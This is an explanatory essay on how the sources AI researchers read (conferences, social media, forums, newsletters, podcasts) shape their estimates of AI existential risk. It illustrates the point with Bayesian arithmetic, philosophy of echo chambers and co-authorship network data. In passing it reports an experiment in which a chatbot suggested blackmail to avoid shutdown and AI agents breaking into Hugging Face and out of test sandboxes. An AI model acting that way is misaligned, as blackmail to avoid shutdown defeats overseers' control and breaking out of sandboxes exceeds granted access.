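# Information bubbles and source selection among AI researchers: how the channels people read shape their models of AI risk

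## What AI researchers read and why it might matter

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about how dangerous AI is, and they get their information from different places. "AI risk" covers the harms that AI may cause, from present ones such as biased decisions and fraud to human extinction. Researchers disagree most sharply about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People in the field often summarize their view of it as a single number called p(doom), their stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

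Researchers' estimates of the risk from AI cover nearly the whole scale. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put his below 0.01 percent, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, put his at 99.999999 percent. Both figures appear in TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*. Technical training does not account for the gap. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI, yet he is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned, according to Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, as International Business Times Australia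 reported in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Concern also extends beyond a few famous researchers. More than half of the AI researchers in a survey covered by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

Estimates of AI risk differ partly because people are answering different questions. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which doesn't necessarily mean extinction. Both figures are in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In June 2024,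 Hinton gave two numbers, more than 50 percent on his own assessment and 10 to 20 percent after allowing for what other people think. Which opinions people allow for depends partly on whom they read and talk to.

Most of the disagreement remains on closer examination, though. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract arguments from hundreds of conversations on Lex Fridman's long-form interview podcast. It paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other speakers, producing 9,182 pairs. According to the models' classifications, no one person could hold both conclusions in 82 percent of these pairs, compared with 37 percent for arguments about jobs. LeCun and Yampolskiy, who were both guests, agree that extinction is unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast capabilities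 will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Neither question has a known answer, so a person's choice of sources could plausibly have a large effect on their views about both. The analysis covers only what guests said on one podcast, and the reasons they gave may differ from the ones that convinced them.

### The camps

Researchers and writers in the AI safety community focus on the risks of catastrophic harm and loss of control of advanced AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces this community to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and to effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good. The AI ethics community focuses on the present social harms of AI, such as discrimination and surveillance. Many of its members think talk of extinction draws money and attention away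 from people AI is hurting now. Engineering-minded critics respond that calls for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model.

A third camp treats AI as an ordinary technology. Its best-known advocates, the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and institutions to adapt along the way. Others, including industry leaders with ties to the White House, want faster progress. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) summarises their argument that unnecessary guardrails would endanger American control of the most powerful models.

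These groupings are loose. In *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis on evaluating AI, Johnson (2026) separates ethics from safety "for the sake of convenience" and warns that researchers dispute even the names. Some people also fit more than one group. Hubinger, for example, works for a company that is building the kind of system he fears.

### The channels and how each one selects

Authors choose which conferences to submit to, and the conferences then select papers by peer review. Roytburg and Miller gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and found that 6,442, about 6 percent, were on safety or ethics. Three of the twelve conferences specialise in such subjects, so a researcher who keeps up with general machine-learning proceedings will see little of either. The server arXiv, where researchers post papers before review, rejects very little, and its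 readers rely on keyword alerts, colleagues and social media to find papers. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, so their count misses work that circulates only as preprints or forum posts.

On X, a ranking algorithm picks posts largely by how likely a user is to react to them. Bluesky, a smaller rival, lets users choose among feeds, including one that lists posts from the accounts they follow in chronological order. Reach on X can be very large and uneven. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI, his earlier employer, of "gambling with our lives", his post drew over 110 million views by Axios's count. A later post in the same thread, in which he insisted that this was not a marketing stunt, had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it.

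LessWrong, a discussion forum that grew out of a community of writers on rationality, selects posts by vote, giving more weight to members with a strong record. The Alignment Forum, its smaller sister site for technical safety research, accepts posts only from approved members. Both favor arguments that existing members find good, which helps with quality but puts newcomers who reject the premises at a disadvantage. The term p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, seems to come from a 2009 comment on LessWrong and has since become small talk. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a complaint about people trading these numbers at parties.

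Newsletters and podcasts reflect the judgement of whoever writes or hosts them. Narayanan and Kapoor write one newsletter and Zvi Mowshowitz, who puts p(doom) at 70 percent, writes another, so people who subscribe to only one get different news depending on which they chose. A podcast host can offset this by inviting guests with a range of views. Koçak and colleagues counted 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral conclusions about existential risk on Fridman's podcast. LeCun and Yampolskiy appeared only fifteen episodes apart, but someone who listened to just one of them would have missed that balance.

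Only employees hear the talk inside companies, and they are there because the company hired them and they chose to join. Coxon wrote that senior people phrase things to sound sensible in the press while expressing fear to colleagues. If he is right, even outsiders who read every public statement miss the fear that insiders hear. The same words may also mean different things inside and outside a company. Axios observed that a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, while to outsiders it sounds like a safety alarm about an aircraft.

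General news favours conflict and surprise, and headlines favour them more. Forlini's headline attaches LeCun's "zero concerns" to human extinction, but in her article the phrase refers to recent incidents of AI agents going astray. He did say he was not worried "at all" about extinction, so the headline does not misstate his view, but anyone who quotes it as his words is misquoting him. Online video favours conflict and surprise too. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. It flopped at first. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, it reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper. Money also affects which videos people see. ControlAI, a British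 safety nonprofit, had just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, and 1.6 million for a single collaboration that it paid for.

Hostile commentators look for the claims their opponents would rather not defend, so their criticism is useful to those opponents but gives an unreliable picture of them. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, dismisses p(doom) as a hunch expressed as a percentage. Her table of well-known people's estimates has five entries and omits LeCun and others near zero, which makes the industry look more uniformly alarmed than it is. Satire is even more selective, because a joke needs a target that the audience already finds ridiculous.

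AI assistants now summarise all of these sources for many readers. The wording of a question affects which sources an assistant retrieves, and the summary leaves out most of their content. It can also add claims that the sources don't state. When Koçak and colleagues had models reconstruct speakers' arguments, the models supplied at least one unstated premise for 76 percent of the conclusions. The models were meant to do this, and two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers, but someone who asks an assistant to summarise a podcast gets no such check.

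### Four terms for a narrowed view

Writers on the subject use several terms almost interchangeably, but the problems these terms describe have different remedies. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, defines an epistemic bubble as a set of sources from which some relevant voices are missing, by choice or accident. A machine-learning researcher who reads only general conference papers and the posts of former classmates may never have come across a serious argument from either the safety or the ethics community. Nobody intended this, and the researcher may have no opinion about the missing authors. The remedy is exposure, and a good paper from the missing community can be enough.

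Selective exposure, the tendency to choose sources that agree with what one already believes, is one way information bubbles form. For example, someone who thinks p(doom) is meaningless might cancel a safety newsletter and subscribe to Narayanan and Kapoor's instead. Giving this person one more safety article does little, because they still choose sources the same way. A better remedy is to set a rule for choosing sources before knowing what the sources conclude.

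A filter bubble forms when a ranking algorithm narrows what a person sees. After a user lingers on a few posts about Coxon's resignation, X may fill the feed with predictions of catastrophe, which the user may mistake for a shift in expert opinion. A chronological feed or a subscription that no algorithm ranks can help, but the bubble is hard to notice because users cannot see what the ranking has left out.

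An echo chamber is a group whose members have learned to distrust outside voices. Remarks that could feed such distrust are easy to find on both sides of the AI debate. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and spoke of "paranoia" among effective altruists in the laboratories. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collected dozens of insults that sceptics had aimed at people like him, then called the more extreme sceptics "deniers", by analogy with climate-change denial. Neither remark creates an echo chamber by itself, and a charge of bias may be true. But a reader who accepts either man's description has a reason to discount the other camp before hearing it. Nguyen argues that exposure to outside views can then backfire, and that repair has to begin with restoring trust.

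Much of the research on the public blurs these distinctions. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers 129 studies of social media, most of them American, and uses "echo chamber" for filter bubbles too. The definition it cites as typical is based on repeated contact with like-minded people and does not mention distrust. Studies in this literature that report echo chambers may therefore be describing what Nguyen would call bubbles.

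### Why the effect of reading is hard to measure

A weather forecaster who relies on bad sources finds out within days, but someone forecasting extinction gets no such correction. Shendruk's main complaint is that AI-caused extinction has no record from which to compute a rate, and she quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that forecasters have no special knowledge to draw on. Hinton concedes part of the point, saying of his own 10 percent figure that "nobody knows how to estimate it". In a 2022 forecasting exercise that Shendruk describes, answers within nearly every group of participants ranged from 0 to about 75 percent.

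Waiting ten years would do surprisingly little to settle the disagreement between Hubinger and LeCun, even though their forecasts differ a thousandfold. Hubinger's figure implies a probability of just under 90 percent that humanity will still be here in 2036, and LeCun's implies more than 99.99 percent. If humanity is still here then, the likelihood ratio will be about 1.1, meaning that this outcome was about 1.1 times as probable on LeCun's view as on Hubinger's. An observer who began at even odds between the two would end at roughly 53 to 47 in LeCun's favour.

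Events along the way do supply evidence, so Shendruk's objection goes too far if it means that nothing bears on the question. But the camps interpret those events differently. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Los Angeles Times presented the break-in as partly what people worried about losing control of AI had long feared. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain such tests.

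The other obstacle is reverse causation, since beliefs also shape what people read. If regular LessWrong readers have a higher p(doom) than other researchers, the site may have persuaded them, or they may have gone there because they were already worried. A third factor could also cause both the reading and the worry. One candidate is academic discipline. Johnson argues that safety researchers tend to judge a system by what it does, while ethics researchers look at the social setting that produced it, and that these habits come from different disciplines. Researchers also learn what to read from their discipline, so their training could shape both their reading and their views on risk.

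Yampolskiy attributes scepticism about AI risk partly to people who have not read the literature, or have met only its weaker arguments, and partly to researchers whose careers depend on AI. If the first two explanations are right, reading the stronger arguments should change minds. But someone who finds the idea far-fetched has little reason to read about it, so not having read the literature could equally be a result of scepticism.

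Nguyen argues that if a person trusts a group because its members think the Paleo diet is best, their unanimous praise of the diet should count for far less than the same agreement in a group chosen on other grounds. This holds even if each member reached the view independently. The same applies to a researcher who follows twenty people on X because of their views on AI risk and then notices that all twenty agree.

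Some kinds of evidence overcome these obstacles better than others. Theory can show that a careful person could go wrong through their choice of sources, but not how many people do. Network and text analysis can measure separation. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of co-author links stay within safety or within ethics, but this doesn't show whether the separation produced the beliefs or the beliefs produced the separation. Surveys can record what a person reads and their p(doom), but they usually do so only once and rely on memory. Results also depend on the method. Hartmann and colleagues found that studies of who connects with whom tend to detect echo chambers, while surveys and studies of everything people see tend not to.

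Experiments can separate the effect of reading on belief from the effect of belief on reading, because the researcher assigns the reading. Most last days or weeks and recruit members of the public, so their results may not apply to a scientist who has followed one forum for ten years. Tournaments in which experts argue with opponents study more relevant people, but without a comparison group they cannot distinguish the effect of the arguments from that of news in the meantime. First-hand accounts give the order of events that surveys miss, such as which job, friend or essay came before a change of mind, but they come from people who chose to tell their story. Coxon's report of what his colleagues say in private is valuable because few outsiders hear such talk, though he published it on the day he resigned.

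## How a choice of sources can distort a careful reader's beliefs

A reader can weigh every post fairly and still end up with a badly mistaken view of AI risk because of how the posts reached them. Philosophers and forum writers have described several ways this can happen without laziness or bad faith, and simple arithmetic shows how large the errors can get.

### Counting one argument ten times

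Suppose a reader gives a 5 percent probability to an existential catastrophe from AI, then reads ten posts arguing that one is coming. The reader treats each post as modest evidence, 1.5 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule revises a probability by multiplying its odds by this likelihood ratio. The reader starts at odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying by 1.5 for each of the ten posts raises the odds about 58-fold, to roughly 3 to 1, or a probability of 75 percent.

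That answer is right if the ten authors found ten separate reasons. If all ten repeat one argument from one essay, the reader has a single piece of evidence and should multiply by 1.5 only once, which gives about 7 percent. If the ten posts contain three separate arguments, the answer is about 15 percent. The reader judges each post the same way in all three cases, but the right answer depends on the number of separate arguments, which a feed doesn't display.

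Nguyen illustrates this error with an image from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a man goes through a stack of identical newspapers and grows more confident with each copy. People can act as copies too, as when the followers of Nguyen's imagined "Guru Jane" repeat whatever she tells them. Hearing from a dozen of them is the same as hearing from her.

Repetition is some evidence for an argument when the people repeating it would have rejected a bad one. Nguyen gives the example of climate change, where most scientists rely on specialists and haven't analysed the data themselves, but have good grounds for choosing whom to rely on. If a careful researcher passes on 90 percent of the sound arguments she sees and 30 percent of the unsound ones, her repost triples the odds that the argument is sound. A repost from a fan who shares everything by a favourite author adds no evidence.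 Even a hundred careful reposts can only make the reader sure that the argument is sound, without making it prove any more than it does.

A reader who combines estimates such as p(doom) can easily count the same opinions twice. The lower of Hinton's two 2024 figures, for instance, already allows for what other people think, so a reader who averages it with those people's own estimates counts their views twice. A p(doom) given without explanation does not show whether it already takes other people's views into account.

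Treating independent sources as one is the opposite error, and it is just as large. Nguyen points out that conspiracy theories often work by giving independent critics a single hidden origin, so that a thousand climate scientists count as one. A sceptic who assumes that everyone worried about extinction got the idea from Yudkowsky would treat ten separate arguments as one and stay near 7 percent when the evidence supported 75. A safety researcher who attributes every objection from the AI ethics community to academic fashion makes the same mistake. To correct it, both would need to find out where the arguments came from.

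### Arguments from one side only

A channel may pass on only the arguments that favour one conclusion, even when every argument is separate and true. Yudkowsky analysed this problem in two essays from 2007. In *The Bottom Line*, an auctioneer is selling two sealed boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Various signs help indicate which one, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who writes "box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page and then fills the space above with every sign that favours box B and none that favour box A.

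The signs on the page are all real, but the arguer would have written the same conclusion whichever box held the diamond, so the conclusion itself shows only which owner paid more. Someone who lists the signs on both boxes before working out a probability reaches a conclusion that depends on what those signs are.

The problem is harder for a listener who cannot see the boxes and has only the arguer's true but selected statements. The second essay, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, illustrates this with a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, both equally likely at the outset. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky argues that the probability that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

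The probability that the coin favours heads varies widely depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker picked flips four, six and nine before seeing any results, each head is evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, and the probability rises from 50 to 89 percent. If the speaker names three heads whenever there are at least three, the report is weak evidence, because even a coin that favours tails produces three or more heads in 70 percent of such runs, and the probability rises only to about 59 percent. If the speaker names every head and leaves out the tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability falls to 6 percent.

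If at least three alarming AI incidents happen in any ordinary week, a newsletter that describes three every week gives readers almost no evidence about whether incidents are becoming more common. The same is true of a newsletter that debunks three exaggerated claims a week. Each item is still evidence that the particular thing happened, and for some questions one case is enough. For example, a single well-documented case of an AI agent breaking out of a test environment refutes the claim that this cannot happen.

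Readers of the essay argued about when the listener should correct for the arguer's bias. One suggested lowering the probability as soon as a hired arguer starts speaking. Yudkowsky replied that it should start at 50 percent, rise with each point the arguer makes, and drop sharply when he finishes, because only then does the listener learn that he has no more points. In the coin example, suppose the speaker names the heads one at a time, in random order, until none are left. After the fifth head, the listener should put the probability at 81 percent if there may be more to come, and at 50 percent once the speaker stops. Another commenter added that the listener need not wait for the end, since people usually lead with their best points and a weak opening is already a bad sign.

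Posts keep arriving in a social media feed whatever the state of the evidence, so the arrival of another one means very little, and the reader never sees an arguer run out of points.

A weak argument is also evidence of what a speaker left out. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief*, an essay on the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern, treats arguments as data points scattered around an average. If a speaker presents only the best arguments available, a weak one implies that the rest are worse, so the listener can reasonably become less confident in the speaker's conclusion. The essay offers this as a rational explanation of the "backfire effect", in which people hold a belief more firmly after hearing arguments against it.

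How much a weak argument should change a reader's mind depends on who selected it. A weak argument for extinction risk from AI counts against the claim when it comes from an advocate who is trying hard to persuade. The same argument counts for almost nothing when a hostile critic posts a screenshot of it to mock it, because the critic was looking for weak arguments. A sceptic who knows the AI safety literature mainly through such screenshots, and assumes they show its best arguments, will become far too confident in their scepticism.

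Some selection may also weaken the case of the side doing it. A safety researcher who discovers an easy way to build a dangerous system has good reason not to publish it, and company staff can't publish confidential results. The public case for existential risk could therefore be weaker than the case that includes unpublished evidence. But readers can't give this possibility much weight, because anyone can hint at secret evidence, and a company may also hold unpublished results that are reassuring.

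Courts deal with selected evidence by hearing two opposed sides, on the theory that one side will have a motive to bring up each fact. Yudkowsky thinks two skilled advocates for opposite sides are almost as good as one honest inquirer when a question has only two possible answers, but warns that real questions often have more than two sides. For example, someone who subscribes to one newsletter predicting catastrophe from AI and another predicting abundance will read a debate between people who agree that AI will soon be enormously powerful. They may never encounter Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts on that point, or the AI ethics community's concerns.

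Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss evidence that still counts. A person who is annoyed by an opposing argument usually knows their own side's best arguments already, so learning that the opponent chose the evidence gives them no reason to imagine further evidence in their own favour. Someone hearing about a subject for the first time, from one side, has much more reason for caution.

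The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that views harden in like-minded groups partly because members hear a skewed pool of arguments. Begby (2022), in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, thinks this is naïve about politics, because people at the extremes tend to know the other side's standard arguments and find them unconvincing. If AI researchers are similar, exposing them to more of the other side's arguments would change few minds, and an explanation of their disagreement about AI would have to include whom they trust.

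### Warnings about critics

Nguyen describes how disagreement can strengthen the distrust inside an echo chamber. He imagines a cult leader who teaches that alien ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the group, and that the ghosts will deny they exist and call the group a cult. When outsiders do so, the leader's prediction comes true, so the criticism leaves the followers' beliefs intact and gives them a reason to trust the leader more.

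Nguyen takes this idea from Begby, who calls it evidential preemption. Its standard form is "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p". In *Evidential Preemption* (2021), Begby observes that anyone with good reason to accept a speaker's claim also has good reason to trust the speaker's reading of the evidence for it. If the speaker adds that others will object, and that their objections are misleading or already accounted for, the listener has reason to accept this too. Because the listener then fully expects the objection, hearing it does little to change their beliefs. Begby calls the manipulative use of this technique "epistemic grooming", but he thinks the technique can also be helpful, as when a doctor warns a patient about a misleading website.

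Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, agrees that warning people that others will disagree can persuade them, but denies that the warning gives them any new reason to ignore critics. In his example, a stranger who is asked for the time says it is two o'clock and warns that others may say four, which makes the stranger less believable. A law professor's warning about critics of her view on abortion law may work better, but only because the listener already had reason to think her a better source than most of those critics. If she warns that other law professors disagree with her, she weakens her own case.

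On Butzer's view, a warning about disagreement only means that the listener should take it into account sooner. Suppose a trusted speaker has made a reader 60 percent confident in a claim, and learning that a competent critic disagrees would halve the odds, lowering that confidence to 43 percent. A warning that competent critics disagree should cause that drop immediately. The critic's later appearance then changes nothing, as Begby predicts. A reader who stays at 60 percent throughout has never taken the disagreement into account.

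Begby's argument is strongest when a listener knows that the speaker is reliable and knows nothing about the critic. Butzer replies that the disagreement should still count for something, though perhaps not much, and he seems to be right about the bare fact that a critic disagrees. Neither position gives a reader grounds to skip the critic's reasons, which a warning like "they will tell you we are wrong" doesn't mention.

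A fulfilled prediction supports the person who made it only if it would have been less likely to come true had that person been mistaken. Outsiders would reject the story about Martian ghosts whether it was true or false, so their rejection should not raise anyone's trust in the leader who predicted it.

"Doomers are a cult" is a warning of this kind. ("Doomer" is an unfriendly word for someone with a high p(doom).) Someone who accepts it will expect doomers to respond with very long essays, private jargon and great confidence, so a safety researcher's careful 10,000-word reply seems to confirm it. But people with good arguments on an unfamiliar subject also write at length and invent terms, so such a reply is about as likely whether or not the warning is true. The phrase can also harden the views of people in the AI safety community who have told each other that outsiders will call them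 a cult, because they see their prediction come true, as Nguyen's imaginary followers do.

The charge could still be accurate, and Nguyen's definition suggests how to check. To belong to an echo chamber, a person must share its core beliefs, including some that justify distrusting outsiders. People alarmed about existential risk disagree widely about its probability, from Hinton's lower figures to Yampolskiy's near-certainty, so holding a particular p(doom) is evidently not required, though agreeing that the question is serious might be. The important test is whether members dismiss an objection because of who made it. Jargon is weaker evidence, although Nguyen cites research finding that private vocabulary helped separate the American radio host Rush Limbaugh's audience from everyone else. The word "cult" is disputed, and Nguyen notes that some scholars of religion see the standard account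 of cult indoctrination as a way to discredit minority faiths.

Saying that sceptics have not read the arguments sounds milder than accusing them of bad faith, since it alleges only ignorance. It is also easier to check, because one can ask a sceptic what they have read. It becomes a preemptive warning when people use it to explain every possible reply. They say that a sceptic who raises a familiar objection has not read the answer to it, and that a sceptic who has read everything has not understood it. Since no reply could then count against the claim, sceptics' replies are not evidence for it.

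Even where critics are uninformed, people may conclude too much from that. A critic who knows nothing about the arguments gives a reader no evidence in either direction, so the critic's disagreement should leave the reader's p(doom) unchanged. It would be a mistake to raise it because uninformed people scoff, or to lower it because many of them do.

Begby (2022) argues that it can be reasonable to treat an opponent's belief in a claim as evidence against it. People need others to supply information and check their reasoning, so they have to choose whom to rely on. Someone with good grounds for a belief should expect well-informed people to share it, and can therefore take systematic disagreement over many issues as a sign that a person is poorly informed. A reader who thinks a certain camp is right only 40 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions should lower their confidence in a claim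 from 50 to 40 percent on hearing that the camp accepts it.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 40 percent is hard to justify for AI. That figure requires scoring the camp on questions whose answers are known, and existential risk isn't one of them. A reader who scores the camp by its disagreement with their own view of existential risk is assuming what they wanted to find out. Begby's argument also concerns political questions that mix values and facts. It is less convincing for a factual question, such as how quickly AI will learn to do research, on which someone with different politics may know more than the reader.

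The order in which people meet the arguments can matter too. The philosopher Thomas Kelly's explanation, as Begby describes it, is that people spend more time looking for flaws in arguments against their views and therefore find more. This is a sensible way to spend limited time, but it favours whatever a person believed first. Nguyen describes a teenager raised in an echo chamber who energetically investigates new sources, but checks their credentials by standards learned at home and rejects those that fail. A graduate student who learns about AI risk entirely from one research group may be in a similar position. Another student who read the same papers in a different order could come to trust different people.

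### Models of whole communities

Philosophers of science use computer simulations to study how these habits add up when many people share results. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, adapted a model from economics to simulate scientists who choose repeatedly between a familiar method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. Each scientist uses whichever method currently looks better, then revises their estimate of the new one using their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to. Zollman found that in some circumstances a community was more likely to settle on the better method when its members saw fewer of each other's results, though it took longer to do so.

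In a simplified case, a familiar method works half the time and a new one works either 60 or 40 percent of the time. Everyone is 55 percent confident that the new method is better, and it is. The first team to try it gets only four successes in ten, a result that bad or worse having about a one in six chance of occurring. Anyone who sees the result should drop to 35 percent confidence and go back to the familiar method. If the whole community sees it, nobody tries the new method again or discovers the mistake. If only a few teams see it, the others keep testing and eventually learn the true rate. A widely read post that declares some approach to AI safety hopeless could do similar damage if everyone who might have tried the approach reads it in the same week.

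Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, varied the settings of Zollman's model and found that fewer links help mainly when learning is hard, with few scientists, little data and two methods that are almost equally good. They argue that only results that hold across many settings should guide advice to real communities, so cutting links is poor advice. Zollman (2012), in *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus*, found that more contact between people with different opinions can help them agree and find the truth, but does not always do so.

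Research on AI safety may well be one of the hard cases, since data are scarce and many approaches look about equally promising. Even so, Zollman's result gives an individual little reason to read less. The benefit goes to the community, and it depends on isolated teams running experiments that others would have stopped and eventually sharing the results. Someone who merely reads one forum adds no evidence and is slower to learn what the rest of the field has found.

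Distrust does more damage than sparse links in a related model from Cailin O'Connor and James Owen Weatherall's 2018 paper *Scientific Polarization*. Its scientists also test methods and share honest results, but they give less weight to results from colleagues whose beliefs are further from their own. Suppose a result from a fully trusted source would raise a reader's belief from 20 percent to 50 percent. Under one version of this rule, the same result raises it only to 35 percent if the source's belief is 25 points away from the reader's, and not at all if the gap is 50 points or more.

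Early differences, which may be due to luck, become permanent. Scientists who happen to get discouraging results abandon the better method. They stop producing evidence about it and discount the evidence from those who still use it. The community splits into stable camps, one of them wrong, although nobody lies and scientists would get better results with a true belief. Discounting evidence in this way seems prudent to each scientist, since people who are badly wrong about one thing often do produce unreliable results.

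A reader can apply the same rule to AI without noticing. Someone with a low p(doom) may discount an experiment on deceptive AI because the researchers have a high p(doom). Worried people are more likely to run such experiments, so this reader may end up discounting most of them. A safety researcher can do the same with reassuring results from an AI company. The model shows that two camps can stay divided even when honest evidence is freely available, but not how often real researchers discount evidence this way. Weatherall and O'Connor's *Fake News!*, a review of work on misleading online content, argues that models in which reasonable people polarise make misinformation harder to define. One difficulty is that readers in such a model can end up with false beliefs even though no one has told them anything false.

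### When narrow reading is sound

Nobody can read everything. The safety and ethics papers that Roytburg and Miller counted average about three a day. Jennifer Lackey (2021), in *Echo Chambers, Fake News, and Social Epistemology*, offers the main philosophical defence of people who rely on a few sources. She defines an echo chamber as a closed arrangement of sources, without the distrust in Nguyen's definition, and argues that it is harmless in itself. In her example, Donald Trump's reliance on Fox News, she argues that the problem was the source's unreliability, not his reliance on a single source.

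Relying on one good source can be better than balancing several poor ones. If five independent sources are each right 60 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, a reader who follows the majority will be right 68 percent of the time. A reader who follows one source that is right 90 percent of the time does much better, with a fifth of the effort. Adding four of the weaker sources for balance would only distract that reader.

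The comparison changes when the reader cannot tell how good the single source is. If it is equally likely to be a source that is right 90 percent of the time or one that is right 40 percent of the time, relying on it gives 65 percent accuracy on average, slightly worse than relying on the five mediocre ones. Using several sources protects against having picked a bad one, and this helps most when readers have no way to check their choice.

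Begby's defence depends on whether people reason well given what they know, not on whether their group is reliable. He thinks a reasonable person can land in an unreliable group through bad luck. He argues that where public debate is hostile and full of deception, a circle of trusted allies may be the best protection available. Nguyen accepts a version of this, since an anti-Nazi in Germany during the rise of the Nazi party would have done well to distrust most people. Both cases assume that the surrounding debate really is corrupt, and in an argument between AI researchers, each side can easily persuade itself that the other is corrupt.

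*The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* (2022) argues, against Lackey, Begby and others, that all bubbles and echo chambers are flawed in themselves and that people in one should try to get out. One reason to think so is that people who hear only supporting arguments have fewer grounds for even their true beliefs, and can't tell how well those beliefs would stand up to a good objection. This is a real drawback, but it doesn't show that every reader should make the effort to avoid it on every subject, since a researcher who relies on one excellent source for news about computer chips loses little.

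Narrow reading is easiest to defend when a reader can check the source's record and chose it for that record rather than for its conclusions. The source also has to cover the subject. Nguyen gives the example of reliable aesthetics professors who keep their friends well informed about opera and ballet, but not about their country's slide into fascism. An accurate machine-learning newsletter that never mentions surveillance has the same gap, and a reader who checks only its accuracy won't find it.

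Readers can check much of what they read about AI. For example, they can open a few papers to see whether a newsletter describes them correctly. Claims about existential risk are much harder to check. Nguyen uses the term "cognitive island" for a subject on which no test can establish who the experts are, and suggests that morality and art may be examples. Forecasts of extinction are somewhat easier to assess, because the people who make them also make claims about how quickly AI will improve and how AI agents will behave, and events have already shown some of these claims to be right or wrong. A good record on such claims is a reason to take someone more seriously on extinction, but a limited one, since a person could be right about the speed of progress and wrong about whether people can recover from a failure. A busy researcher can therefore reasonably rely on one good source to learn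 what a new paper found, but has much less reason to take a p(doom) from one source.

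## Maps of who works with, follows and cites whom

The errors described above are most likely where people who disagree about AI risk also draw on separate sources. Simulations such as Zollman's take the links between people as given. Several researchers have tried to measure real links in AI, using author lists, the wording of papers and posts, follower lists on X, citation counts and descriptions of how one community recruits. None of these records contains what anyone read, so any conclusion about reading is a guess. Two people who write a paper together have probably read some of the same things, and someone who cites a paper has probably at least seen it.

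### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of co-author links stay within safety or within ethics. This is the most direct measurement of the separation, but also the easiest to over-read. To find the papers, they wrote lists of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias", and kept every conference paper that matched at least one term. On 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the lists matched 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers, but with false-positive rates of 41 and 56 percent. They therefore had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, discard papers whose main topic was neither subject, which cut about 11,800 papers to 6,442. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions and agreed with nearly all of them.

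The model decided only which papers to keep. The word lists still determined whether a paper counted as safety or ethics. A paper that matched only safety terms was "pure" safety, one that matched only ethics terms was "pure" ethics, and the rest were mixed. Some safety terms are very broad, such as "testing" and "validation," so a paper on gender bias that mentions testing counts as mixed. The labels also don't sort researchers by how worried they are, since a paper on stopping chatbots from giving out bomb recipes counts as safety however likely its authors think an AI catastrophe is.

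Researchers also disagree about what "safety" covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the simple view, which counts any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety research, conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their own field. Under that definition, most of the ethics papers would also be safety papers, leaving little divide between the two fields to measure.

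Roytburg and Miller built a network of 4,564 authors, each with at least two papers, and linked any two who had written a paper together. They measured homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves, as the share of a group's links that go to other members of the group. That share was 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers.

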